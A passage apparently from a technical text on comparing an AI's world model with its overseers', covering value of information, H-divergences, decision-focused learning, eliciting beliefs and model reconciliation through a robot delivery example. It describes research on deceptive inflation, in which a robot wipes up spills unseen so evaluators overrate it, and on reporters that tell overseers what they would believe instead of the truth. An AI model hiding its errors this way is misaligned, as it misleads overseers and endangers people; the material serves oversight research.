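2. Run each policy in both models from the same starting states, and compute its value in each.
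3. For every pair in the wrong order, record the difference in both models. Keep the larger difference as well as the smaller, since the smaller one alone can hide a serious loss.
4. Optimize a policy in each model, add the results to the list and repeat the comparison.
5. Increase the amount of optimization and see whether the inversions grow.

For tests on a real robot, Yu and colleagues suggest, at a minimum, ranking three to five policies of clearly different strength and checking whether the plans that score highest in the model succeed when the robot carries them out.

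Confirming a ranking can take many real trials. Ariq and Ahmad designed a method that rejects a policy only when real trials show that another is better. They hoped to save trials by starting both policies from the same state, so that the model's errors would be similar for both and cancel. But the policies drifted apart over 500 steps, and the errors were almost unrelated. After 64 real episodes, the method could certify its choice in 13.2% of cases in the running task and none in the walking task.

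## Putting a value on settling a disagreement

Comparing two models can turn up more disagreements than anyone has time or money to investigate. The *value of information* helps decide which to investigate first. It is the expected gain from learning which model is right before choosing an action, compared with choosing now. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* credits the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer and recommends using it to find the uncertainties that matter most to the choice of action.

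The calculation needs a *credence* for each model, meaning a probability that the model is right. If pₖ is the credence in model k and Vₖ(a) is the value of option a in that model, then

value of information = Σₖ pₖ maxₐ Vₖ(a) − maxₐ Σₖ pₖ Vₖ(a)

The first term is the expected result of choosing after learning which model is right. The second is the expected result of choosing the option with the best average result across the models.

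### The delivery example

Suppose someone thinks the AI and its overseers are equally likely to be right about the spill rate. The fast route is then worth (8.9 + 4.5)/2 = 6.7 on average, so the best choice is the slow route, worth 8. Someone who knew the true rate would take the fast route at a rate of 1% and the slow route at 5%, for an average of (8.9 + 8)/2 = 8.45. Knowing the spill rate is therefore worth 8.45 − 8 = 0.45. Knowing how often the lamp is on is worth 0, because the best route is the same either way.

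The figure changes with the credence given to the overseers' model:

| Credence in the overseers' model | Choice without more information | Value of knowing the spill rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | fast | 0 |
| 10% | fast | 0.35 |
| 20.5% | either | 0.72 |
| 50% | slow | 0.45 |
| 80% | slow | 0.18 |
| 100% | slow | 0 |

Plotted against credence, the value of settling the disagreement rises in a straight line to a peak where the choice changes, then falls more gently in another straight line. The slopes differ because the information might prevent a loss of 3.5 to the left of the peak, but might only recover a missed gain of 0.9 to the right.

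Real analyses show the same pattern. *Health and economic burden of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) disease*, which compares ways of protecting young children in 72 countries, varies how much a health system would pay for better health. As that amount rises, the value of information generally peaks twice, once at each point where the best strategy changes.

These figures are for one delivery. If the answer applied to the next 1,000 deliveries, it would be worth 450 at even odds, which could justify an expensive investigation.

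A real test rarely gives a certain answer. Suppose the robot practises the fast route with harmless water. If the two models start at even odds, a test of 20 trips is worth nothing, because even 20 trips without a spill would leave a 30% credence in the overseers' model, and the slow route would still be the better choice. A test needs at least 33 trips for any result to change the choice. A test of 100 trips is worth about 0.27 per later delivery, or 59% of the value of knowing for certain.

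### Several disagreements at once

Suppose the two sides also disagree about a lift on the slow route. The route is worth 8 if the lift works, as the AI's model predicts, and 5 if it is broken, as the overseers expect. Suppose too that each side is equally likely to be right on each question, and that the questions are independent.

| What one learns first | Expected value of the best choice | Gain |
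|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.7 | – |
| Lamp | 6.7 | 0 |
| Lift | 7.35 | 0.65 |
| Spill rate | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Spill rate and lift | 7.7 | 1.0 |

The spill rate should be settled first. Once it is known, whether the lift works no longer matters, because the fast route is better at a 1% spill rate and the slow route is better at 5% either way. The separate values therefore can't be added up, and they are worth recalculating after each answer.

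Li, Ferrari and colleagues (2019), in *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, ranked two kinds of uncertainty by the value of resolving them. They combined 37 published models of Ebola with 27 sets of assumptions about how spending affects the success of each intervention. With larger budgets, settling the disagreement between the disease models was more valuable. With a tight budget, finding out how well the interventions would work was equally valuable. Better information could reduce expected cases by more than half.

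### Competing models of an epidemic

Shea, Tildesley and colleagues (*Adaptive Management and the Value of Information*, 2014) calculated the value of knowing how far foot-and-mouth disease spreads between British farms. They compared three models of its spread and four culling policies. Only two policies were best under at least one model, and the table gives their costs in millions of pounds.

| Model of spread | Cull infected farms and their dangerous contacts | Cull neighbouring farms too |
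|---|---|---|
| Mostly local | 55 | 82 |
| As in the UK in 2001 | 1,901 | 1,162 |
| Flatter, with more long-distance spread | 221 | 378 |

(The published table gives 221 for the last entry as well, but the paper's averages imply about 378.)

If the three models are equally likely, the wider cull is the better choice, at an average cost of £540.7 million. Knowing the right model would reduce this to £479.5 million, so the information is worth £61.2 million. With half the credence on the 2001 model and the rest split evenly, the information is worth £45.9 million. Based on the costs in the table, its value peaks at about £82 million, when the 2001 model has a credence of about 11%.

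Much of this value is lost if the disagreement is settled late. Shea and colleagues also considered learning the right model one month into an outbreak and then changing the policy. This would save £20.1 million if the models were equally likely, but only £0.8 million with half the credence on the 2001 model. If the models are equally likely, being able to change the policy later also makes the narrower cull the better starting policy.

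### H-divergence

The value of information can also serve as a distance between two distributions. Zhao, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences that Affect Decision Making*, define a family of such distances called *H-divergences*. The user first chooses a set of actions and a loss for each action and outcome. H(p) is then the lowest expected loss that any single action can achieve when outcomes follow the distribution p. The Jensen–Shannon form of the divergence compares an even mixture of two distributions with each one separately:

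D(p, q) = H(½p + ½q) − ½[H(p) + H(q)]

In the delivery example, the uncertain outcome is whether a fast trip would end in a spill, and the loss is minus the payoff.

| Distribution | Spill rate | Best route | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's model | 1% | fast | −8.9 |
| Overseers' model | 5% | slow | −8 |
| Even mixture | 3% | slow | −8 |

The divergence is −8 + (8.9 + 8)/2 = 0.45, which is also the value of information at even odds. The two are always equal because the mixture represents the beliefs of someone who gives each model a credence of one half. Another divergence in the family subtracts the smaller of H(p) and H(q) instead of their average, which gives 0.9.

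Zhao and colleagues prove that an H-divergence is zero exactly when some action is optimal under both distributions. It is therefore zero between the models with spill rates of 2% and 5%, although the two are not value equivalent.

Other choices of action and loss give familiar divergences:

| Action | Loss | Resulting divergence | Delivery example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a route | Minus the payoff | Value of information at even odds | 0.45 |
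| State a probability for each outcome | Minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happens | Ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.102 for the lamp, 0.0075 for the spill |
| Guess the fast route's payoff | Four times the squared error | Squared difference between the averages | 19.36 |

The second row gives every outcome equal weight, so the lamp counts for nearly 14 times as much as the spill. The measure in the third row gives 19.36, the same as the value-aware loss, and is the simplest case of the squared *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares the averages of many features at once. Zhao and colleagues show that every squared maximum mean discrepancy is an H-divergence.

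To estimate an H-divergence, one draws m samples from each distribution, pairs them, and builds a mixed sample of size m by flipping a coin to choose one member of each pair. An action chosen to fit a finite sample looks better than it is, and this bias depends on the sample's size. The mixed sample therefore has m samples rather than all 2m, which keeps the biases comparable. Rare, expensive outcomes still require a lot of data. With a payoff range of 110, the paper's bound requires about 520,000 samples from each model to keep the chance of a false reading of 0.45 below 5%. Collecting that many samples is feasible with two simulators but not with real deliveries.

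### Tests of H-divergence

Zhao and colleagues first used H-divergences to test whether two sets of samples come from different distributions. They compared their method with six others, setting the false-alarm rate of each at 5%. On a standard set of handwritten digit images, their method detected the difference every time with 200 samples. The next best method detected it 55.5% of the time with 200 samples and 99.6% with 400. H-divergences can therefore be sensitive, but the aim here was to detect any difference, not only those that affect a practical choice.

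Two other experiments used losses chosen to reflect a user's concerns. In one, the goal was to find the features that best predict a person's income, with different penalties for errors about different groups.

| Errors that count most | Features selected |
|---|---|
| All equally | education, capital gains, sex, age, occupation |
| Those about people with low incomes | education, capital gains, relationship, marital status, sex |
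| Those about people with high incomes | education, capital gains, sex, age, race |

Three features appear in every list, so the change of loss affected only part of the answer.

The other experiment compared the weather in 1981–1999 with the weather in 2000–2019 at stations around the world. For farming, the action was to choose one crop for a whole period, and the loss came from a model of crop yields and prices. For energy, the action was to choose a mix of solar, wind and traditional generation. The divergence measures the extra loss from keeping one choice for both periods instead of adapting. The affected regions on the resulting maps differed between farming and energy. Zhao and colleagues present this as an illustration, and each period has only about 20 years of data per station.

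### Training a model on regret

Regret can be used to train models as well as to compare finished ones. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) defines the loss of a prediction as the regret from the decision it leads to. If the true spill rate is 5%, a prediction has a loss of 3.5 if it is below 1.8% and 0 if it is above. Training on such losses is called *decision-focused learning*, and it is the one-step counterpart of training on value-aware losses in sequential problems.

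The value of information is the lowest average regret of any single option. At even odds, the average regret is 1.75 for the fast route and 0.45 for the slow one.

This loss is hard to minimise because it is flat almost everywhere and then jumps, so a small change in the prediction usually doesn't change the loss or show which way to adjust. Elmachtoub and Grigas replace it with a smoother upper bound. They prove that minimising the bound also minimises the original loss if the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average. The fast route's payoff varies in neither way, so this guarantee wouldn't cover it. *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization* (Donti, Amos and Kolter, 2017) instead calculates how the best decision shifts as the model changes, which works when the decision shifts smoothly. This method improved performance by 38.6% in scheduling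 electricity generation.

Decision-focused models can be less accurate and still lead to better decisions. In *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (2018), models trained for accuracy were almost always more accurate than decision-focused ones but gave worse solutions. On a budget-allocation task, the two decision-focused models had the largest squared errors and the best solutions.

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) and an earlier survey with the same main title (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) give similar accounts of when decision-focused training is worthwhile. It tends to do better than ordinary training when no model in the chosen family is correct, because it puts the unavoidable errors where they do least harm. When the family contains the correct model, ordinary training usually learns faster, because regret discards information. For example, if the true rate is 5%, predictions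 of 2% and 50% have the same loss when they lead to the same decision.

Mandi and colleagues expect decision-focused learning to perform better in most real applications because these involve uncertainty. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify this, since a model can describe a random process correctly. The stronger reason is that most models of real processes are too simple.

The two surveys also note that most of the theory covers single decisions with known constraints, and that a model trained for one set of tasks may not suit a new one. *DT²* (2026) trains models to rank a given set of policies well, rather than only to ensure that the policy that is best in the model is a good one.

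Liu's survey also offers a simple rule for collecting data, which is to stop when every plausible prediction leads to the same decision. More data might change the route if the plausible spill rates run from 1% to 5%. If they run from 3% to 7%, more data would make the estimate more accurate but could not change the route.

### What the answer depends on

The credences can be the hardest input to agree on. If the AI is certain of its own model and the overseers are certain of theirs, both will calculate that settling the disagreement is worth nothing. The calculation is useful only if the credences give both models a non-negligible probability.

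The formula assumes that whoever chooses the route weighs both models. If the AI would act only on its own model, it would take the fast route, and at even odds settling the disagreement would be worth 1.75 instead of 0.45. Both figures are averages, so neither shows that a wrong choice could lose 3.5.

Changing the loss can change which action is best and whether settling a disagreement has any value. If the loss from a spill were 1,000 instead of 100, the slow route would be best under both models, so knowing the spill rate would be worth nothing. Shea and colleagues found that the ranking of culling policies changed when the aim was to end an outbreak quickly instead of cheaply.

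The value of settling a disagreement depends just as much on the available options. Settling whether the spill rate is 2% or 5% is worth 0 while the slow route is open. If the only alternative to the fast route is waiting until tomorrow, which has a value of 5, settling it is worth 0.25 when the two rates are equally likely. Based on the first figure, nobody would have investigated the disagreement in advance. The UK did not use vaccination in the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak but later added it to its contingency plans, and Shea and colleagues note that a new option like this means repeating the analysis.

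If settling a disagreement has a value of zero, we can check how fragile that result is by finding which alternatives would change it. The disagreement between 2% and 5% starts to matter if the best alternative to the fast route is worth between 4.5 and 7.8. No such range exists for the lamp, because its two probabilities give the fast route the same value. The disagreement about the lamp would matter only if there were an option whose payoff depended on the lamp, such as paying someone to switch it off.

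## Finding out what an AI and its overseers each predict

The delivery example started with two known spill rates. In practice, the overseers' model is in their heads and the AI's is often in the weights of a neural network. The overseers and the AI may never have stated the chance of a spill as a number. Someone has to get comparable predictions from both before applying any of the earlier measures.

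### Reading a probability from a choice

People often give vague answers when asked for a probability, but their choices can reveal a more precise one. An overseer who prefers the slow route, worth 8, must think the spill rate is above 1.8%. To find the overseer's estimate, p, one can vary the slow route's payoff until the overseer is indifferent between the routes. If that happens at 4.5, then 10 − 110p = 4.5, so p is 5%. An AI that predicts a 1% rate would be indifferent at 8.9. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a proof that uses this method repeatedly, with each point of indifference giving an equation for one probability.

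This method requires knowing the payoffs, because an unusual choice could come from either an unusual world model or an unusual reward. One can check the payoffs separately by offering gambles with known odds, such as coin flips.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) infers beliefs from longer sequences of actions, such as those of a person steering a robot by remote control. It looks for the dynamics under which the person's actions would be nearly optimal for a known task, and treats those dynamics as what the person believes. Fitting a model to the robot's movements would instead recover how the robot really behaves. The method assumes that the person's beliefs stay fixed, so it suits people who have had some practice but still find the robot unintuitive. It would infer the wrong beliefs for someone who is still learning, or who understands the robot but steers badly.

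### What feedback reveals when people see only part of the picture

People also reveal beliefs when they rate an AI's behaviour. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. Anyone who knew what the evaluators believed could have interpreted their approval as approval of grasping.

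Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their theory, evaluators see only part of what happened, form a belief about the rest, and judge the AI by the expected return under that belief. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), does not account for the gap between belief and reality, so the AI learns to do what looks best to the evaluators.

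Suppose the robot can wipe up a spill before anyone sees it. When a fast trip leaves a dry floor, the overseers think there is a 1% chance that the robot spilled something and wiped it up, so they score the trip at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. A robot that always wipes up its spills gets 8.9 for the fast route and 8 for the slow one, so it learns to take the fast route. If the true spill rate is 5%, the fast route is worth only 4.5.

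Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The policy looks better than the truly best policy because people overestimate it more. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which the AI gives up real value to avoid being underestimated, as a robot would if it stopped every metre to photograph the dry floor. Lang and colleagues prove that the best-looking policy must have at least one of these faults if it isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The proof assumes that what happens fully determines what the evaluators see.

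### Human belief models

Lang and colleagues describe a belief as a probability distribution over everything that might have happened, which is more than anyone holds in mind. Lang and Forré use *features* instead, such as whether the chemicals spilled. Their human belief model lists the features, how strongly each is present in every possible course of events, and how strongly the person believes each is present after a given observation. It can also restrict the values that the person might assign to the features. Then

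true return = Σ (actual strength of feature × its value)

feedback = Σ (believed strength of feature × its value)

If the belief model is known, one can try to work back from the feedback to the values. Here are three observations that the overseers might make after a fast trip:

| Observation | Belief in safe delivery | Belief in visible spill | Belief in hidden spill | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
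| Dry floor | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 8.9 |
| Puddle | 0 | 1 | 0 | −100 |
| Dry floor and a wet mop | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −45 |

The first two rows don't determine the values. They fit a safe delivery worth 10 and a hidden spill worth −100, but also a safe delivery worth 8 and a hidden spill worth +98. An AI trained on the second set would try to hide spills. Lang and Forré call this remaining freedom the *ambiguity*, which is the set of all changes in return that one can produce by changing the features' values without changing the feedback.

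Adding the third row leaves only 10 and −100, which removes the ambiguity. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the actual features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of the features that people believe are present after various observations. The overseers can be wrong about the mop, as long as the belief model records what they thought. In an example from Lang and Forré, a reviewer overlooks a security flaw in a piece of code, so the feedback can't show whether such flaws are bad. Adding another piece of code in which the reviewer notices a flaw resolves this.

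Knowledge about values can help too. If hidden and visible spills are known to be equally bad, the first two rows are enough.

Nobody knows exactly which features another person thinks in terms of, so Lang and Forré also define a weaker requirement. One belief model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of returns and feedback that the other allows. If a model covers the true one and has no ambiguity, any values that fit the feedback give the right returns. For example, the model in the table covers a simpler one in which the overseers think only of "a spill", because it can give both kinds of spill the same value. But the extra freedom can add ambiguity, so the model in the table needs all three observations, while the simpler one needs only the first two.

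The evidence that this helps in practice is thin. Lang and colleagues tested it with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Accounting for those beliefs led to the best policy in three of four cases, while ordinary RLHF never did. The one failure was due to ambiguity, and they attribute one of the successes to luck. They also prove that, without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. For example, if hidden and visible spills are equally bad, assuming a 2% chance of a hidden spill instead of 1% would raise the inferred value of a safe delivery from 10 to 11.1.

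Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from the internal features of a large AI model. One could prompt the AI model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version, so that it has the same blind spots as a person. They did not test these ideas.

All this work infers values from known beliefs, whereas comparing world models requires inferring beliefs from known values. If the payoffs are agreed, beliefs can be calculated from scores. For example, a score of 8.9 for a dry floor implies a (10 − 8.9)/110 = 1% belief in a hidden spill. But that belief is about a trip that has already happened. The overseers' forecast for the next fast trip is a different number, which still has to be obtained by asking them or observing their choices.

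### Asking the AI

An AI's predictions are easiest to find when it has an explicit world model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for instance, predicts in text what an agent will observe next, given the history and the agent's action. One can estimate a spill rate from such a model by entering the same situation and action many times and counting the spills. At a rate of 1%, 1,000 runs give a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The result describes the AI's expectations only if the AI uses this model to choose its actions.

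If there is no explicit model, one can ask the AI for a probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred each language model's underlying belief from many responses, then tested how well a single stated probability could replace that belief in predicting the model's other responses. The stated probability achieved over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance for the best models, but was a much poorer summary for weak ones.

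Other studies found larger gaps. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that language models' internal beliefs about hidden information in games were more accurate than their stated beliefs. It measured the internal beliefs with *probes*, simple predictors trained on a network's internal activity.

An AI may also act against a belief it has stated. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) looked at turns when an agent had too little evidence and its stated belief still listed several possible answers. Depending on the setting, agents committed to an answer on 3% to 68% of these turns. In one group of games, a new training method reduced the share of premature answers from 64–95% to 35–43%. The improvement came from acting on the stated beliefs, though at least one other method in the comparison produced more accurate beliefs.

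A capable model's stated probability is therefore a reasonable first estimate, but it needs checking against the model's choices.

### Recovering a model from the AI's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently competent agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities of its environment. Their method gives the agent a series of either-or goals. In the delivery example, one could tell the robot that it will make 100 fast trips and will succeed if it either presses a green button and has at most r spills, or presses a red button and has more than r. The button it presses shows which outcome it thinks is more likely.

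| r | Chance of at most r spills, 1% rate | Chance of at most r spills, 5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 4% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 44% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 62% |

As r rises, a robot acting on a 1% spill rate switches from red to green at r = 1, and one acting on a 5% rate switches at r = 5. Each robot switches at the median number of spills it predicts, so the switching point gives an estimate of the rate it is acting on.

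The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and with probabilities that don't change. Suppose that for every goal made up of at most n sub-goals in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

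With δ = 0.1 and n = 100, the limit is 1.5 percentage points for a true rate of 1% and 3.3 points for a true rate of 5%. The two ranges overlap, so the guarantee can't distinguish the two sides of the dispute. At n = 1,000, the limits fall to 0.5 and 1.0 points, and the ranges no longer overlap. For a rarer event with a true rate of 0.1%, the limit at n = 1,000 is 0.15 points, which is more than the rate itself, so an agent can meet the conditions without knowing how likely a rare disaster is.

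Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem assumes that the agent is good at achieving its goals in reality, so it recovers the true probabilities. This is an important limit for anyone comparing an AI's predictions with its overseers'. Suppose the true spill rate is 5% and the AI acts on 1%. At r = 1, it bets on at most one spill and succeeds 4% of the time, whereas the other bet would have succeeded 96% of the time. Recovering the AI's own model requires assuming that its choices are nearly optimal according to that model. Richens and colleagues show that the same method and error bound then apply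 to the AI's beliefs, right or wrong. But if the AI plans badly or isn't pursuing the goals it was given, the recovered beliefs may not be the ones it holds.

They also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is competent only at goals it must reach in one step. The goals in their proof are either reached or missed, but when payoffs can be adjusted, a one-step choice can still reveal a probability, as it did when the slow route's payoff was adjusted.

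*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment. The proof for partly random agents requires δ to be below one half.

Real agents are good at some things and bad at others, so Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, check one transition at a time. Where the agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, the error is at most

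1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

At n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this limit is 0.7 points for a spill rate of 1% and 1.2 points for 5%, less than half the earlier limits. In a maze with 625 cells, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at transitions that had passed the check, but it often went round in circles when its task involved a pen and paper at transitions that had failed.

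However, the check needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, as a reference, and an AI and its overseers lack this when they disagree about the spill rate. Lu and colleagues also show that when an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent. We therefore can't tell from bad choices alone whether the agent's model or its planning is at fault. *Math for AI safety* lists recovering world models from behaviour as an open problem.

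### Networks that predict well without a coherent model

These methods look for a single set of probabilities behind the AI's choices, but a network can make good predictions without having one. One test compares the network's predictions after different sequences of events. If two of the robot's trips end at the same junction, the network should predict the same possible moves after both. If they end at different junctions, it should predict that some later move is possible from only one of them. A network can fail these checks even if it usually predicts the next move correctly.

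Vafa and colleagues built a test on such distinctions in 2024. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports that generative models failed it. The evidence from board games is mixed. Some researchers argue that networks trained on records of chess games learn a model consistent with the rules, but one study found that a network trained on Othello had only a fragmented model.

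*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a follow-up by Vafa and colleagues, introduces the *inductive bias probe*, which examines how a network adapts to new tasks. The tester proposes a world model, then gives the network a small dataset whose correct answers depend only on the state in that world model. For example, the tester could label a few trips by whether the chemicals spilled and see how the network labels others. If its labels change with the lamp, it has not organised the trips around spills.

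If a network fails such tests, it may not have a single predicted spill rate. One warning sign is an estimate that changes with the wording of the question or with irrelevant details of the robot's earlier route.

### When the two sides use different concepts

The AI and its overseers may both answer clearly but use the same word for different things. Suppose the AI distinguishes large spills, with a probability of 1%, from small leaks, with a probability of 4%. The overseers count both as spills and put the total at 5%. The two sides then agree about what will happen and only appear to disagree because they define "spill" differently. If the AI scores a small leak at 10, the same as a safe delivery, it still values the fast route at 8.9, while the overseers value it at 4.5. This is a disagreement about values, which evidence about spill rates can't resolve.

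Adding large spills to small leaks is a simple case of what Lang and Forré call a linear translation between concepts. They prove that a belief model covers the true one if such a translation turns the belief model's features into the person's features and matches the person's beliefs. Translating in the other direction is impossible here, because nobody can tell from the overseers' 5% how many of the spills are small. Bisimulation metrics can compare models with different states when both are available as tables, but a neural network's concepts don't come with labels.

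Research on *eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano and colleagues began in 2021, aims to get an AI to report what it knows in terms that people understand. The central difficulty, restated in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), is that a system trained to answer questions about an AI's knowledge might become either a *direct translator*, which reports what the AI internally represents, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence. The two give identical answers if the overseers can see every spill in the training examples. They differ when the robot wipes up a spill that nobody saw, because the human simulator would report a clean delivery.

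Probes can partly get around this problem. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments in which probes recovered the right answer from a network's internal activity even when its output was wrong. But a probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. The study of strategic games checked for this by training the same kind of predictor directly on the information given to the network. If that predictor does as well as the probe, the probe's success is only weak evidence that the network itself represents the answer.

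To collect predictions that can be compared, one could proceed as follows:

1. Define each event by something both sides could measure, such as more than 10 millilitres of liquid on the floor.
2. Ask the AI and the overseers separately for the probability of each event under each action, including actions they would not take.
3. Estimate the same probabilities from choices with known payoffs.
4. Repeat the questions with different wording and irrelevant details changed.
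5. Stage some cases in which the testers know the truth but the overseers would be misled, and see whether the AI reports the truth or what the overseers would believe.

A mismatch between the second and third steps needs explaining before anyone compares the two models. If the AI states a spill rate of 5% but switches routes at 8.9, it may be acting on a different belief from the one it stated, or it may not accept the agreed cost of a spill.

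## Sorting disagreements between an AI and its overseers into harmless and dangerous

In most of the delivery example, the AI and its overseers agree on the payoffs. But training may give an AI different payoffs from its overseers'. Whether a disagreement between their world models looks harmless then depends on whose payoffs are used in the calculation.

### Whose values to use

If the AI values a spill at 10, the same as a safe delivery, the fast route is worth 10 at any spill rate, so the two models are value equivalent under the AI's values. Its model doesn't need to represent spills. But its choice of the fast route loses 3.5 by the overseers' values if the spill rate is 5%.

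This can happen even if the AI penalizes spills. If it scores a spill at −20 instead of −100, the fast route is worth 8.5 at a 5% spill rate, which is still more than 8.

The overseers' values should therefore determine how bad a mistake is, but the AI's values still help predict what it will do. Suppose both sides put the spill rate at 5%, and the AI gets an extra 4 if the lamp is on during a fast trip. With its lamp estimate of 50%, the fast route is worth 4.5 + 2 = 6.5 to the AI, so it takes the slow route. If the overseers correct the estimate to 90%, the fast route is worth 8.1 to the AI and it switches, which is 3.5 worse by the overseers' values. The AI's wrong belief about the lamp had kept the robot on the safe route, even though the lamp itself doesn't matter to the overseers.

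The test must also cover policies that the AI might adopt later. A robot that avoids the fast route because of spills behaves just like one that avoids it because of a locked door, until someone unlocks the door. The policies to test should therefore include the AI's present policy, the best policy in each model, the best policy by the AI's own values, and any policy that would become possible if a barrier disappeared.

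### Model reconciliation

The next task is to find the disagreements that make the two sides prefer different actions. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat this as a search problem. A robot has a plan that is optimal in its own model but not in the model of a person watching it. The robot searches for the smallest set of changes to the person's model that would make the plan optimal there too.

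Their method uses classical planning, in which every action has a fixed result. A model is a list of statements about the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. Each change either adds a statement from the robot's model or removes one that the robot's model doesn't contain. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal in M. A set of changes is a *complete* explanation of the robot's plan π if it turns the person's model into a model M̂ in which

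C(π, M̂) = C*(M̂)

In one example, a robot must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. The robot plans to pick up a block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. A person who doesn't know about either requirement expects it to move without tucking in its arm. Telling the person that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the robot's plan optimal in their model.

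That explanation can stop working if the person learns more. Suppose they find out that moving also requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking in the arm lowers it. They would then expect a separate crouch, and the robot's plan would look wrong again. A *monotonic* explanation stays complete no matter which of the remaining differences the person later learns about. The smallest monotonic explanation here is that tucking in the arm lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso.

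To find the smallest complete explanation:

1. Start from the person's model.
2. Try each single change, then each pair of changes, and so on.
3. Find the best plan in each changed model.
4. Stop when the robot's plan costs no more than the best plan.

The search for a monotonic explanation starts from the robot's model instead. It looks for the largest set of differences that the robot could leave unexplained, in any combination, without making its plan suboptimal. The explanation consists of all the other differences. If leaving out some set of differences makes the plan suboptimal, the search can skip every set that contains it.

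In the delivery example, two changes to the overseers' model are possible: setting the lamp probability to 50% and setting the spill rate to 1%. Changing the lamp probability leaves the fast route at 4.5, but changing the spill rate raises it to 8.9, so the spill rate alone is the smallest complete explanation. This explanation is also monotonic, because learning about the lamp later would not affect the choice. The original method only adds and removes whole statements, so it would not reveal that any spill rate below 1.8% is enough.

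Chakraborti and colleagues tested the searches on three standard planning domains, with four problems in each. They made the person's model by randomly deleting requirements and effects from the robot's.

| Domain | Differences between models | Smallest complete explanation | Smallest monotonic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
| Rover | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

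So in two of the domains, most differences did not affect the plan. But random deletions may not resemble real misunderstandings, and the searches were slow. In one BlocksWorld problem, finding a complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. Finding a monotonic explanation in the Rover domain took between half an hour and just over an hour. A faster version, which replaces the check for the best plan with simpler rules, found explanations of the same size in 10 of the 12 problems. In the other two, it returned three changes where a complete explanation needs five.

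A simpler method lists only the differences that concern actions in the robot's plan, but this can miss the reason for the plan. Suppose both sides put the spill rate at 4%, which makes the fast route worth 5.6. The AI thinks the lift on the slow route is broken, which lowers that route's value to 5, while the overseers think the lift works. The AI takes the fast route only because it thinks the lift is broken, but the method leaves out this difference because using the lift is not part of the plan.

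### How people respond to these explanations

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with the same main title, tested the idea on people in a mock search-and-rescue task. In the first study, 22 participants played the robot and explained routes to a teammate whose map was out of date. Participants who could explain however they liked mostly listed every difference between the maps, while those asked to use as little information as possible mostly gave the smallest complete explanation.

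In the second study, 27 participants played the human commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for explanations usually judged correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased.

The robot can also avoid having to explain by doing what the person expects. In the second study, the routes that were best for the robot had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 map corrections. Routes that fully matched the person's expectations needed no corrections but had a cost of 16, and a compromise had a cost of 8.5 with one correction. In the delivery example, matching expectations means taking the slow route, which loses only 0.9 even if the AI is right.

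### When the AI may be wrong

Model reconciliation assumes that the person should move towards the robot's model. If the true spill rate is 5% but the robot's estimate is 1%, a successful explanation would persuade the overseers that it is 1%, and they would approve a route that loses 3.5. The second study shows that people can use true explanations and that their trust rises when they get them, but the robot's map was always correct, so the study doesn't show that people would notice an error in the robot's model.

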